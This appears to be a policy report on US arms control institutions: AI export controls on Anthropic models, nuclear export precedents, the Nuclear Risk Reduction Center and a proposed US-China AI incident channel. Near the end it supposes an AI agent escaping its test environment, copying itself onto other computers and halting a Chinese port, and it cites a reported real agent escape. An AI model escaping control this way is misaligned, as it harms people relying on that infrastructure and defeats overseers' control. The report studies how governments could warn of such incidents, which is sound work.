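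The reported reason was that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. It could have let someone use a model to find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. That is a reasonable concern for a government, but Mayer Brown, a law firm, pointed out that Commerce had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

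On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos, and Anthropic said the government had approved access for American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce ended the controls altogether on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On balance, the controls were closer to a pursuit of American advantage than to restraint. They looked a little like restraint because, for about two and a half weeks, Anthropic gave up sales of a product its government thought too dangerous for unrestricted use. But the order was meant to keep the models from foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. American users were also the first to get one of the models back.

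### The "kill switch" talking points

European politicians took the shutdown as a warning. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real "kill switch" over essential technologies and was "more than willing to use it". Aura Salla, another member, said Europe could not keep relying on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Asian technology executives used the episode to advertise their own products.

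On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats around the world a cable telling them how to respond. Reuters saw the cable, and The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Rubio told diplomats to say that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology or testing it for 30 days before release was not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button". He also told them to promote American AI as the best available and to call attempts to build rival systems from scratch a waste of time and money. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June controls.

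The claim about the button is true only in a narrow sense. The government did not disconnect anyone itself, but its letter led Anthropic to disconnect customers in allied countries within about a day. It would make little difference to a hospital in Finland which of them had cut off its access. The shutdown also ended all use of both models, rather than pausing "narrow uses".

The talking points are more convincing about testing. On June 2, Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity tests before release. These tests delay a new product without taking anything away from people who already depend on it. Rubio had American diplomats defend the tests abroad, which meant arguing for a modest safety measure that applied to American companies. This is one of the few areas where export promotion was clearly compatible with restraint.

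Promoting American AI exports conflicts with the diplomacy of restraint over the power to stop a model. The Declaration suggests the ability to switch a system off as one safeguard, and other governments might be relieved that Washington could stop a dangerous American model within a day. An arms control negotiator might want to offer China that assurance. A diplomat selling the model has to play down the same power, because buyers want to know that they will still have the product next year. If the United States later promised to shut down an American system in an emergency, another government could quote the July talking points and ask whether it was able to.

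Rubio also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as requirements to keep data in the country or follow local rules on content. These measures are mostly civilian, but under the Declaration, a state's own defense staff should be able to audit the data and methods behind its military AI. If a defense ministry asked an American supplier to keep data in the country for its auditors, the US embassy might side with the supplier.

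### Commercial work inside the arms control bureau

ACN, the bureau that now handles arms control, also promotes American exports. In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that its new nuclear cooperation agreements would lead to commercial deals "lucrative for U.S. nuclear industries and American workers". He also counted changes to drone licensing as a success, saying they made it easier for American manufacturers to compete abroad and harder for adversaries to get around the rules. The Political-Military Affairs bureau had shortened the list of weapons that foreigners can buy only through the US government from more than 125 items to 87.

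Drones are close to the subject of the Declaration, since many now carry software that recognizes targets. An office that helps manufacturers sell drones could make testing or human approval of strikes a condition of the license. DiNanno did not mention any such condition. Each condition would also give the buyer another reason to consider a Turkish or Chinese drone, so the office has a reason not to ask for one.

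### What nuclear exports show

Arms control officials have worked on nuclear trade for decades, so that trade offers the best available evidence of what happens when the same people promote an export and guard against its misuse. The United States first combined the two roles at home, in the Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the commission was too lenient with the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

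State still does both jobs abroad. It negotiates 123 agreements, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before any major nuclear export. Congress wrote the main conditions into that section, so a diplomat eager for a deal can't easily drop them. Congress also reviews each agreement before it takes effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then decides whether to license exports of reactors and fuel.

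| | Reactor under a 123 agreement | Chips under the Qatar deal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No explosives or other military use | None announced |
| Who checks | International inspectors, who account for the nuclear material | Commerce, which monitors the security requirements |
| Passing it to others | Only with American consent | Rules on access and checks on customers |
| If the buyer breaks the terms | The United States can demand its material and equipment back in some cases, such as a nuclear test | Commerce could presumably refuse further licenses |

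India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed why such conditions are necessary. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. Both did so on the promise of peaceful use but without international inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in the test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common conditions, so that a buyer could not avoid them by turning to a less strict supplier.

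The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country accepting restraint in order to buy technology. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. It then ordered South Korean reactors whose design used American technology. The United States got the limit it wanted even though no American company won the main contract.

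But the United States has made exceptions for favored partners. In 2008 it persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from the rule that a customer must accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. American companies hoped to sell India reactors, but by 2025 they had not built any there. Washington weakened a rule it had helped write and got very little business in return, though it also wanted India as a partner against China.

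AI exporters have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pax Silica's members control enough of the chip supply chain to start one, but they would have to agree on conditions for use as well as for security. China would also have to join or lack a competitive product, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Buyers can copy a model once they have downloaded it, so a supplier cannot cut them off the way it could stop deliveries of reactor fuel. Sellers can more easily enforce conditions on models that run on their own computers, but that control also makes foreign buyers nervous about a kill switch.

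### Do exports buy influence?

Supporters of exports argue that a country that buys American AI will have to listen to American advice, while one that buys from China won't. The Emirati nuclear agreement supports this view, as the Emirates accepted the limit to get the technology. But a seller gains this influence only if it sets the condition before the sale and would refuse to sell without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a company would have made the sale without help, the government gets nothing in return for its support.

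The history of arms sales suggests that sellers are often lenient with good customers. In December 2016 Barack Obama blocked a sale of guided bomb kits to Saudi Arabia because Saudi air strikes were killing civilians in Yemen. Donald Trump approved the sale a few months later. Joe Biden stopped selling Saudi Arabia offensive weapons in 2021 but lifted the ban in 2024. Biden's ban shows that a seller can use its position to press a buyer, though the Saudis could reasonably conclude that they only had to wait for such restrictions to end.

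The Pentagon insists that its own suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. If American diplomats ask foreign armies to accept limits on how they use American models, a foreign defense minister could fairly ask for the same terms as the Pentagon.

The United States could offer AI exports in exchange for restraint in how buyers use military AI, but its export program does not seem designed to do that. The conditions the Commerce Department has announced protect the technology from China, and diplomats have instructions to reassure buyers that the United States will not interfere. That could change with the first sale to a foreign military, if the State Department asked for testing or human approval of targets in return for its help with financing.

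Negotiating conditions on AI exports would take staff. In July 2026 officials warned that Commerce and State had too few people for their existing commercial diplomacy, IANS reported. State had laid off many of its arms control specialists a year earlier, and a short-staffed embassy is unlikely to spend time adding conditions to a sale that Washington wants.

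## How does the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center work, and how well?

Some of the State Department's arms control work benefits all sides without requiring anyone to give up a weapon or a sale. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is a clear example. A few officers in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the department's headquarters exchange messages with the Russian defense ministry at all hours, every day of the year. Most of the messages are routine, such as a warning that one side is about to test a missile. The government renamed the office the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021 because by then it also handled notices about conventional weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

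### A smaller center than the senators wanted

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The centers would have told each other about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea. In 1983 the senators' working group proposed that the centers also stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism and regularly discuss nuclear doctrine, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). The Pentagon's proposals that year included adding a fax machine to the hotline between the American and Soviet leaders.

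Three scares followed that fall. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On September 26 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet commanders thought a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, might be preparation for a real attack and raised the readiness of some of their forces.

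In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to study the idea of the centers, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on September 15, 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* called the agreement "modest". The agreement did not provide for talks on doctrine, and the centers would mainly pass on notices that other agreements required.

According to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the Americans suggested several roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on nuclear matters only. Some American commentators suspected instead that Reagan's officials had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Both governments probably preferred a modest center. The White House (1988) ruled out any role in managing crises in the directive that set up the American center.

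Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had opposed Nitze's compromise on missiles in Europe, co-led the American delegation at the last round of talks, according to the White House (1987). He disliked most arms control, so he presumably saw little in this agreement that would restrict the United States.

### Why diplomats run one end and soldiers the other

The agreement required each country to put a center in its capital and let each country decide how to staff its own, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The United States chose the State Department and the Soviet Union chose its defense ministry. Neither government seems to have published its reasons.

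The State Department was a natural home for the American center because the messages come from the government as a whole, and most are sent because of treaties that State helped negotiate. But Reagan's directive told the Pentagon to supply the deputy staff director, preferably a senior officer. In 2012 the deputy was an Air Force colonel who had once been a missile launch officer.

The Soviets probably chose as they did because their military had the information. Soviet civilians often knew little about their own country's weapons. During the first talks on long-range missiles, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss details of those weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. A center in the foreign ministry would have had to ask the military for almost every fact it sent.

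The difference could matter in an emergency. An American notice goes to the Russian ministry whose crews watch for missiles, but a Russian notice goes to the State Department, which has to pass it on to the Pentagon.

### How a launch notice reaches Moscow

Suppose the US Air Force plans to test-fire an unarmed missile from California toward the Marshall Islands. Russian satellites may detect the launch, which for the first few minutes could look like the start of an attack. A 1988 agreement requires the United States to tell Russia at least 24 hours ahead when and from where it plans to launch, and where the missile should come down.

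Military staff fill in the agreed form for a launch notice and send the draft to the NRRC. A watch officer proofreads it and checks that it meets the terms of the agreement, and other staff review it, according to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The NRRC then sends the notice in English to the Russian center, which translates it and distributes it to the Russian offices that need it.

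When Russia plans a test, an American communications officer receives the notice and hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable. The center's managers review the cable before it goes to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and to other offices, as staff explained in the US State Department's *Inside the U.S. Department of State* (2012). If a message is too urgent to wait, the watch officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready.

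Each type of notice has its own format, with fixed wording and order. The format helps drafters include everything the treaty requires and makes translation easy enough that a computer can do some of it. The messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so neither side has much reason to write them for the public.

The two governments agree in advance which events require a notice and what it must contain, so nobody needs a senior official's permission to send one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized". American offices argued over clearance once, while the two countries were negotiating the agreement. Either side can also send an unscheduled "goodwill" message, but someone has to decide to send it.

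Staff at the American center work in three eight-hour shifts, and a Russian-speaking officer is always on duty. The center has two backup sites and connects to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable, according to Time, whose reporter visited in late 2023. Staff on the two sides test the line every two hours by contacting each other. They run about 4,400 tests a year, roughly twice the number of notices the two countries exchanged under New START in 2022. Staff would learn of a broken link within two hours, probably before anyone needed to use it.

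### What the center handled from 2017 to 2022

The center's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov six years of the center's traffic figures. The table adds together the notices the United States sent and received.

| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
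| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
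| 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service and other messages | 10 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Total, without cyber notices | 6,258 | 6,237 | 6,560 | 5,056 | 4,168 | 4,976 |

New START accounted for 2,073 of the 4,976 notices in 2022, or about 42 percent. The United States sent 1,182 of the New START notices and received 891. Many reported small events, such as a missile leaving the factory for its base or going in for maintenance. Together they gave each side a running record of where the other's long-range weapons were, and inspectors could check that record.

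About half of the 2022 notices concerned conventional forces in Europe. The United States received 2,405 of these and sent 91, because dozens of European governments report on their forces and the United States is only one participant.

The table has no separate row for launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The center probably counted them under New START, which also covered launches. The drop after 2019 came partly from the pandemic, which stopped most inspections, and partly from the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020.

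### What still flows without New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notices under it. The United States kept sending its own for a few months, hoping that Russia would resume. On June 1 it began withholding notices too, and the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called this and other steps a lawful response to Russian violations. It withheld day-to-day reports on the location and status of its weapons but continued to announce missile launches and major exercises, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

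Officials told Time that Russia's notices would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 number. If nothing else had changed, losing New START would have cut the center's total traffic from 4,976 notices to about 2,900. Russia also left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies suspended their participation, so the actual total is probably lower. The State Department doesn't seem to have published figures for any later year.

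New START expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). This had little immediate effect on traffic, because both countries had stopped sending the notices almost three years earlier. But Russia can no longer restart them just by lifting its suspension, and the two governments would have to agree on a new arrangement.

Two older agreements with no expiry date are still in force, the 1988 agreement on missile launches and the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990). The 1990 agreement requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to announce missile and space launches at least 24 hours ahead. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal but confirmed that it exchanges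 such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

The surviving notices can stop one side from mistaking a test for an attack, but they reveal very little about how many missiles the other side has or where it keeps them. William Alberque, an arms control expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Time that losing this information makes accidents and an arms race more likely. The United States can still watch Russian bases from space, but it has a harder time seeing inside factories and maintenance sheds, where the discontinued notices helped.

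### September 11, 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American forces moved to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Russian commanders might have wondered why, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, therefore had the NRRC tell Moscow about the alert. His message added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

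The center still displays a framed copy of the message, which its staff regard as their best example of what the center is for. One employee exaggerated in the department's 2012 video by saying that no other network could reach the Russian president directly that day. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, recalls in her memoir that she told Vladimir Putin about the alert by telephone, and that he replied that he already knew and had canceled Russian exercises.

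The message was still useful because it gave the Russian defense ministry a written explanation from the American government through a channel that its officers used every day. But Russia had other reassurances, and nobody has shown that its forces would have reacted dangerously without the message.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway's coast. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who spent several minutes with his military leaders considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear strike. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike.

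Norway had followed the usual procedure and told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defense ministry, so the radar crews did not know about the launch.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it is fair to assume that the warning would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it to the Russian risk reduction center. They are probably right, since the center was already inside the defense ministry and its staff handled launch notices as part of their job. Someone there would still have had to alert the radar crews. The actual notice reached the Russian government and then got lost inside it, so a reliable line between the two capitals would not have helped unless the person receiving the message also knew who needed it.

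### Cyber notices

In 2013 the United States and Russia began using their centers for notices about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The American center also handles cyber notices for the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include most of Europe, the United States and Russia. Governments first used the OSCE system to share information about the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers got into American agencies through a software update.

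The center handled only 26 cyber notices between 2017 and 2022. One likely reason is that hackers working for a government try to stay hidden, whereas a country planning a missile test wants others to know that it is harmless. The victim of a hack therefore usually has to send the first message, often without being sure who was responsible. If the other government denies involvement, the victim may have no good way to check.

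### Does it make nuclear war less likely?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have made war through misunderstanding less likely. Rose Gottemoeller is well placed to judge but not neutral, because she was the chief American negotiator of New START, which generated much of the center's work, and later supervised the center as Under Secretary.

The two concede that there is little public evidence that the centers reduce nuclear risk. There was no accidental nuclear war before the centers opened in 1988 and there has been none since, so comparing the two periods can't show whether the centers helped. They suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate and pass on messages. That would show whether the staff do their job well, but they acknowledge that whether the risk falls depends on who reads the messages and how those people react.

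The scares of 1983 suggest some limits to what the center can do. Petrov's satellites showed missiles that nobody had launched, so the United States had no launch to give notice of. Soviet officers could have asked Washington whether an attack was under way, but they would have had only minutes, and little reason to trust the answer. It's also unclear whether the present rules would have covered Able Archer, since it mainly tested command procedures and the surviving agreement on exercises covers those with heavy bombers. A goodwill message might have helped if anyone in Washington had known that the Soviet Union was worried.

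The center also can't do much about deliberate threats. Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States responded by postponing a missile test and leaving its own alert level unchanged. This small act of restraint may well have done more to calm the situation than any notice could.

The best evidence for the center's value is probably that Russia still uses it. Russia stopped sending its New START notices and said it would not resume them until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. It could have added to the pressure by stopping its launch notices too, but it kept sending them and kept its own center staffed, presumably because Russia would also suffer if either side mistook a test for an attack. This suggests that both countries consider the notices worth the small effort, though it doesn't show how much safer the notices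 make them.

### The bill to put the center into law

The American center exists because of an agreement that either country can leave with 12 months' notice and a directive that a president can replace. In March 2026 Representatives Bill Keating, a Democrat, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced *H.R. 8086*, a bill to establish the center by law. Under the bill, the center would report directly to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. In 2012 it was part of the arms control bureau, so the change would make it less vulnerable to mergers like the one in 2025.

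The center already performs most of the duties in the bill, such as exchanging notices around the clock and advising officials on the communications that new agreements will need. The main addition is Mandarin, as the bill requires at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and is proficient in technical arms control. Read literally, this requires someone with all three skills on every shift, though the sponsors may have meant only that both languages should be covered. The center has no equivalent line to Beijing yet, so the requirement looks like preparation for one.

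The Congressional Research Service still listed the bill as a proposal on November 19, 2026, and it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. A law would protect the center only partly, as the 2025 layoffs in the chemical and biological weapons office showed. The language requirement would at least make it harder to leave the NRRC's night shift empty, but the bill authorizes no money to hire the linguists.

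## Could the same arrangement carry warnings of AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Like the NRRC's line to Moscow, it could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But each government has published little more than a sentence about it, and neither has announced a role for the State Department's arms control offices, which have run the Moscow line since 1988.

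### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the two sides may have prepared to discuss different things.

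In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most specific written statement the two governments have made about military AI. It doesn't clearly cover software used to inform a president whether missiles are coming, though the nuclear sentence in the first version of the Declaration probably did.

Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chen (2026) described the round planned for September as the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

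On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier for both sides to accept. Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and the two governments announced the channel at the end of the visit.

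### What is in writing and what officials said

| Meeting | In published statements | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, with another exchange in November; a channel for incidents | Bessent: either government could quickly report a serious incident involving its own models |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | Bessent: Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

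The September agreement is the firmer of the two. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the American text. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical, which suggests that the two sides negotiated the wording. However, the Chinese text says "AI" where the American text says "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had chosen the new term together, but China does not seem to have adopted it.

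Bessent's account of Shenzhen is harder to rely on because he described the agreement in two different ways. He told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. The second would restrict either military very little, since neither is likely to let software start a war.

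China's written account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents the line about human control as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Xi and Trump also approved a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It promises talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI.

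The stricter version would also go beyond what American diplomats had offered elsewhere. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, they refused the phrase "human control" in March and were seeking a non-binding result during the week of the Shenzhen meeting. If Trump did agree to a rule about "any" military decision, the negotiators in Geneva may not have known.

### Who runs the channel?

Bessent has been the channel's main public spokesman and led the American side in September. China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel,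 which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after a warning. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the November exchange took place, unless they meant the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen to count.

State had a larger public role in the 2024 talks in Geneva, where it led the American side jointly with the National Security Council, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the arms control bureaus did not lead those talks either. State's representative, Seth Center, came from the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, which the department closed in 2025.

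China has given its arms control officials a more visible part in AI diplomacy. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Sun's closest American counterparts would be the heads of ACN and ET, and neither seems to have a comparable dialogue with China. But the most prominent Chinese official in the talks with Washington was He Lifeng, who handles trade, although China may simply have matched whomever the Americans sent.

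State's arms control offices may be helping in private, since Treasury would be sensible to ask them how to write a warning. If they aren't, the channel will lack people with experience writing usable notices and keeping a line staffed at night. The channel is also connected to the trade talks, so if a tariff dispute ended those, officials might stop answering messages about AI as well. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months in September, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

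One large advantage of Treasury's leadership is that Bessent can reach the president. An assistant secretary of state would probably have struggled to get an incident channel onto a summit's agenda. But a cabinet member can't run a warning system personally. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize someone to act.

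### Why the existing hotlines are not enough

The United States and China already have a line between their leaders and another between their defense ministries. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. A call on the defense line requires 48 hours' notice. China also left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

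The Belgrade case is especially discouraging because it closely resembled the situations an AI incident channel is meant to handle. The United States had done serious damage, said it was a mistake and wanted to explain quickly. Chinese leaders doubted the explanation and did not want to take the call, and faster equipment would not have changed that.

A channel between duty officers might have worked better than a phone call between leaders. A president may look weak by answering the phone after an attack, but a watch officer can accept a form without making a political decision. The form would at least have arrived by the time the leaders were ready to read it. This works only if the officers exchange messages often enough that receiving one is routine.

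### Two designs from one institute

Karson and Koh published their proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, between the Beijing summit and the September agreement. They want a voluntary channel that carries technical facts about incidents and leaves out accusations, intelligence and wider arguments about AI policy. It would cover risks both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and thefts by criminals. If one government blamed the other for an attack, they would use other channels.

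The institute suggests the State Department as the American host, supported by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State would supply the director and CAISI the deputy, much as the NRRC is led by a diplomat with a military deputy. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen.

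They also expect that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, but they argue that neither side can demand much in return for a channel that both need. They see some evidence that both sides need it. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have made the administration take the risks of advanced AI more seriously.

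The institute's later and more ambitious design, in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the procedures for warnings and review incidents afterward. It would have a coordinating group and several subgroups, with technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from the military and civilian sides. The existing defense channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone straying toward a ship.

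Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular and narrow, and if both sides benefit. But the agreement's record is mixed. It was three years old when the planes collided near Hainan, and China canceled the talks after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024.

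The two designs fit together fairly well because each can do what the other can't. A duty office can pass on a warning in the middle of the night, and a committee that meets a few times a year can settle what counts as an incident. The maritime talks are a good model for the committee's agenda but a poor one for deciding who should receive warnings, given how easily Beijing suspended them. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and warnings about drones and warships would fit better there than in a channel run by civilians.

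### How AI notices differ from nuclear ones

| | Notice of a missile test | Notice of an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One missile, with a launch site and an impact area | Software that may exist in an unknown number of copies |
| Who has the facts | The military that sends the notice | Usually a company |
| When it arrives | At least 24 hours before the launch | After the trouble has started |
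| Who is responsible | The sender | Possibly nobody knows yet |
| How the other side can check it | Satellites and radar | Its own network records, if it knows what to look for |
| What it gives away | Little that satellites would not show | Perhaps a software flaw, or what a secret model can do |

An AI notice would be less believable than a missile notice because it would come after the event. When the United States announces a missile test and the missile lands in the announced area, Russia has some proof that the notice was honest. After a cyberattack, a government might say that its software caused the attack by accident, but a deliberate attacker might say the same. The government could make its notice more believable by including something an attacker would have little reason to send, such as instructions for stopping the software.

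Governments also depend on companies to tell them what happened. CAISI has agreements to test models from the major American developers before release, so it has contacts there, but Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting incidents at home. A 2025 California law gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatened lives. The 15-day deadline is reasonable for a regulator that wants a full account, but too long for a warning.

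### A notice about an escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. At 3 p.m. on a Saturday in Washington, the agent uses a flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. It then breaks into other computers and runs copies of itself on them. Some of those computers belong to a Chinese port operator, and the port's cranes stop. In Beijing it is early Sunday morning, and engineers see an intrusion from American addresses.

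This case is invented, but smaller incidents have happened. A commentary from Tsinghua University cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into a computing environment at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A useful first notice might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notice and time | First notice, Saturday 11 p.m. Washington time |
| Type | AI agent outside its developer's control; unintended |
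| Status | Continuing |
| What happened | The agent left a test environment and is breaking into computers to run copies of itself |
| Where | At least three countries; the sender believes that one Chinese port is affected |
| How to recognize it | A list of network addresses and file signatures |
| How to stop it | Block the addresses, isolate infected machines and close the flaw described in an annex |
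| Not yet known | The number of copies; whether the agent has changed any data |
| Request | Confirm receipt and report further sightings |
| Next update | Within two hours, from a named duty officer |

The notice leaves out the model's design and test scores, which China would like to know but doesn't need in order to protect the port.

The warning could stall first at the company. Its engineers might notice the escape at 6 p.m. and spend hours trying to stop the agent themselves. Its lawyers might advise against telling anyone until they know more, because an early admission could help people who later sue. This could easily be the longest delay, and neither government would know it was happening.

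Next, the company calls CAISI, which may not have anyone to answer on a Saturday night. CAISI's experts have to decide whether the account makes sense, and then other agencies will want to see the draft. An intelligence agency might object to the annex because it had been using the same flaw for spying. The Pentagon might ask whether the notice would reveal how well American agents can break into ports. The interagency process is largely dormant, so it isn't clear who would settle the argument before morning. The agencies would therefore have to authorize AI notices in advance, as they did with the missile notices.

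Sending the form should take minutes if someone can translate it accurately. If the defense line were the only route, an official who asked for a call at 11 p.m. on Saturday could expect to speak on Monday night.

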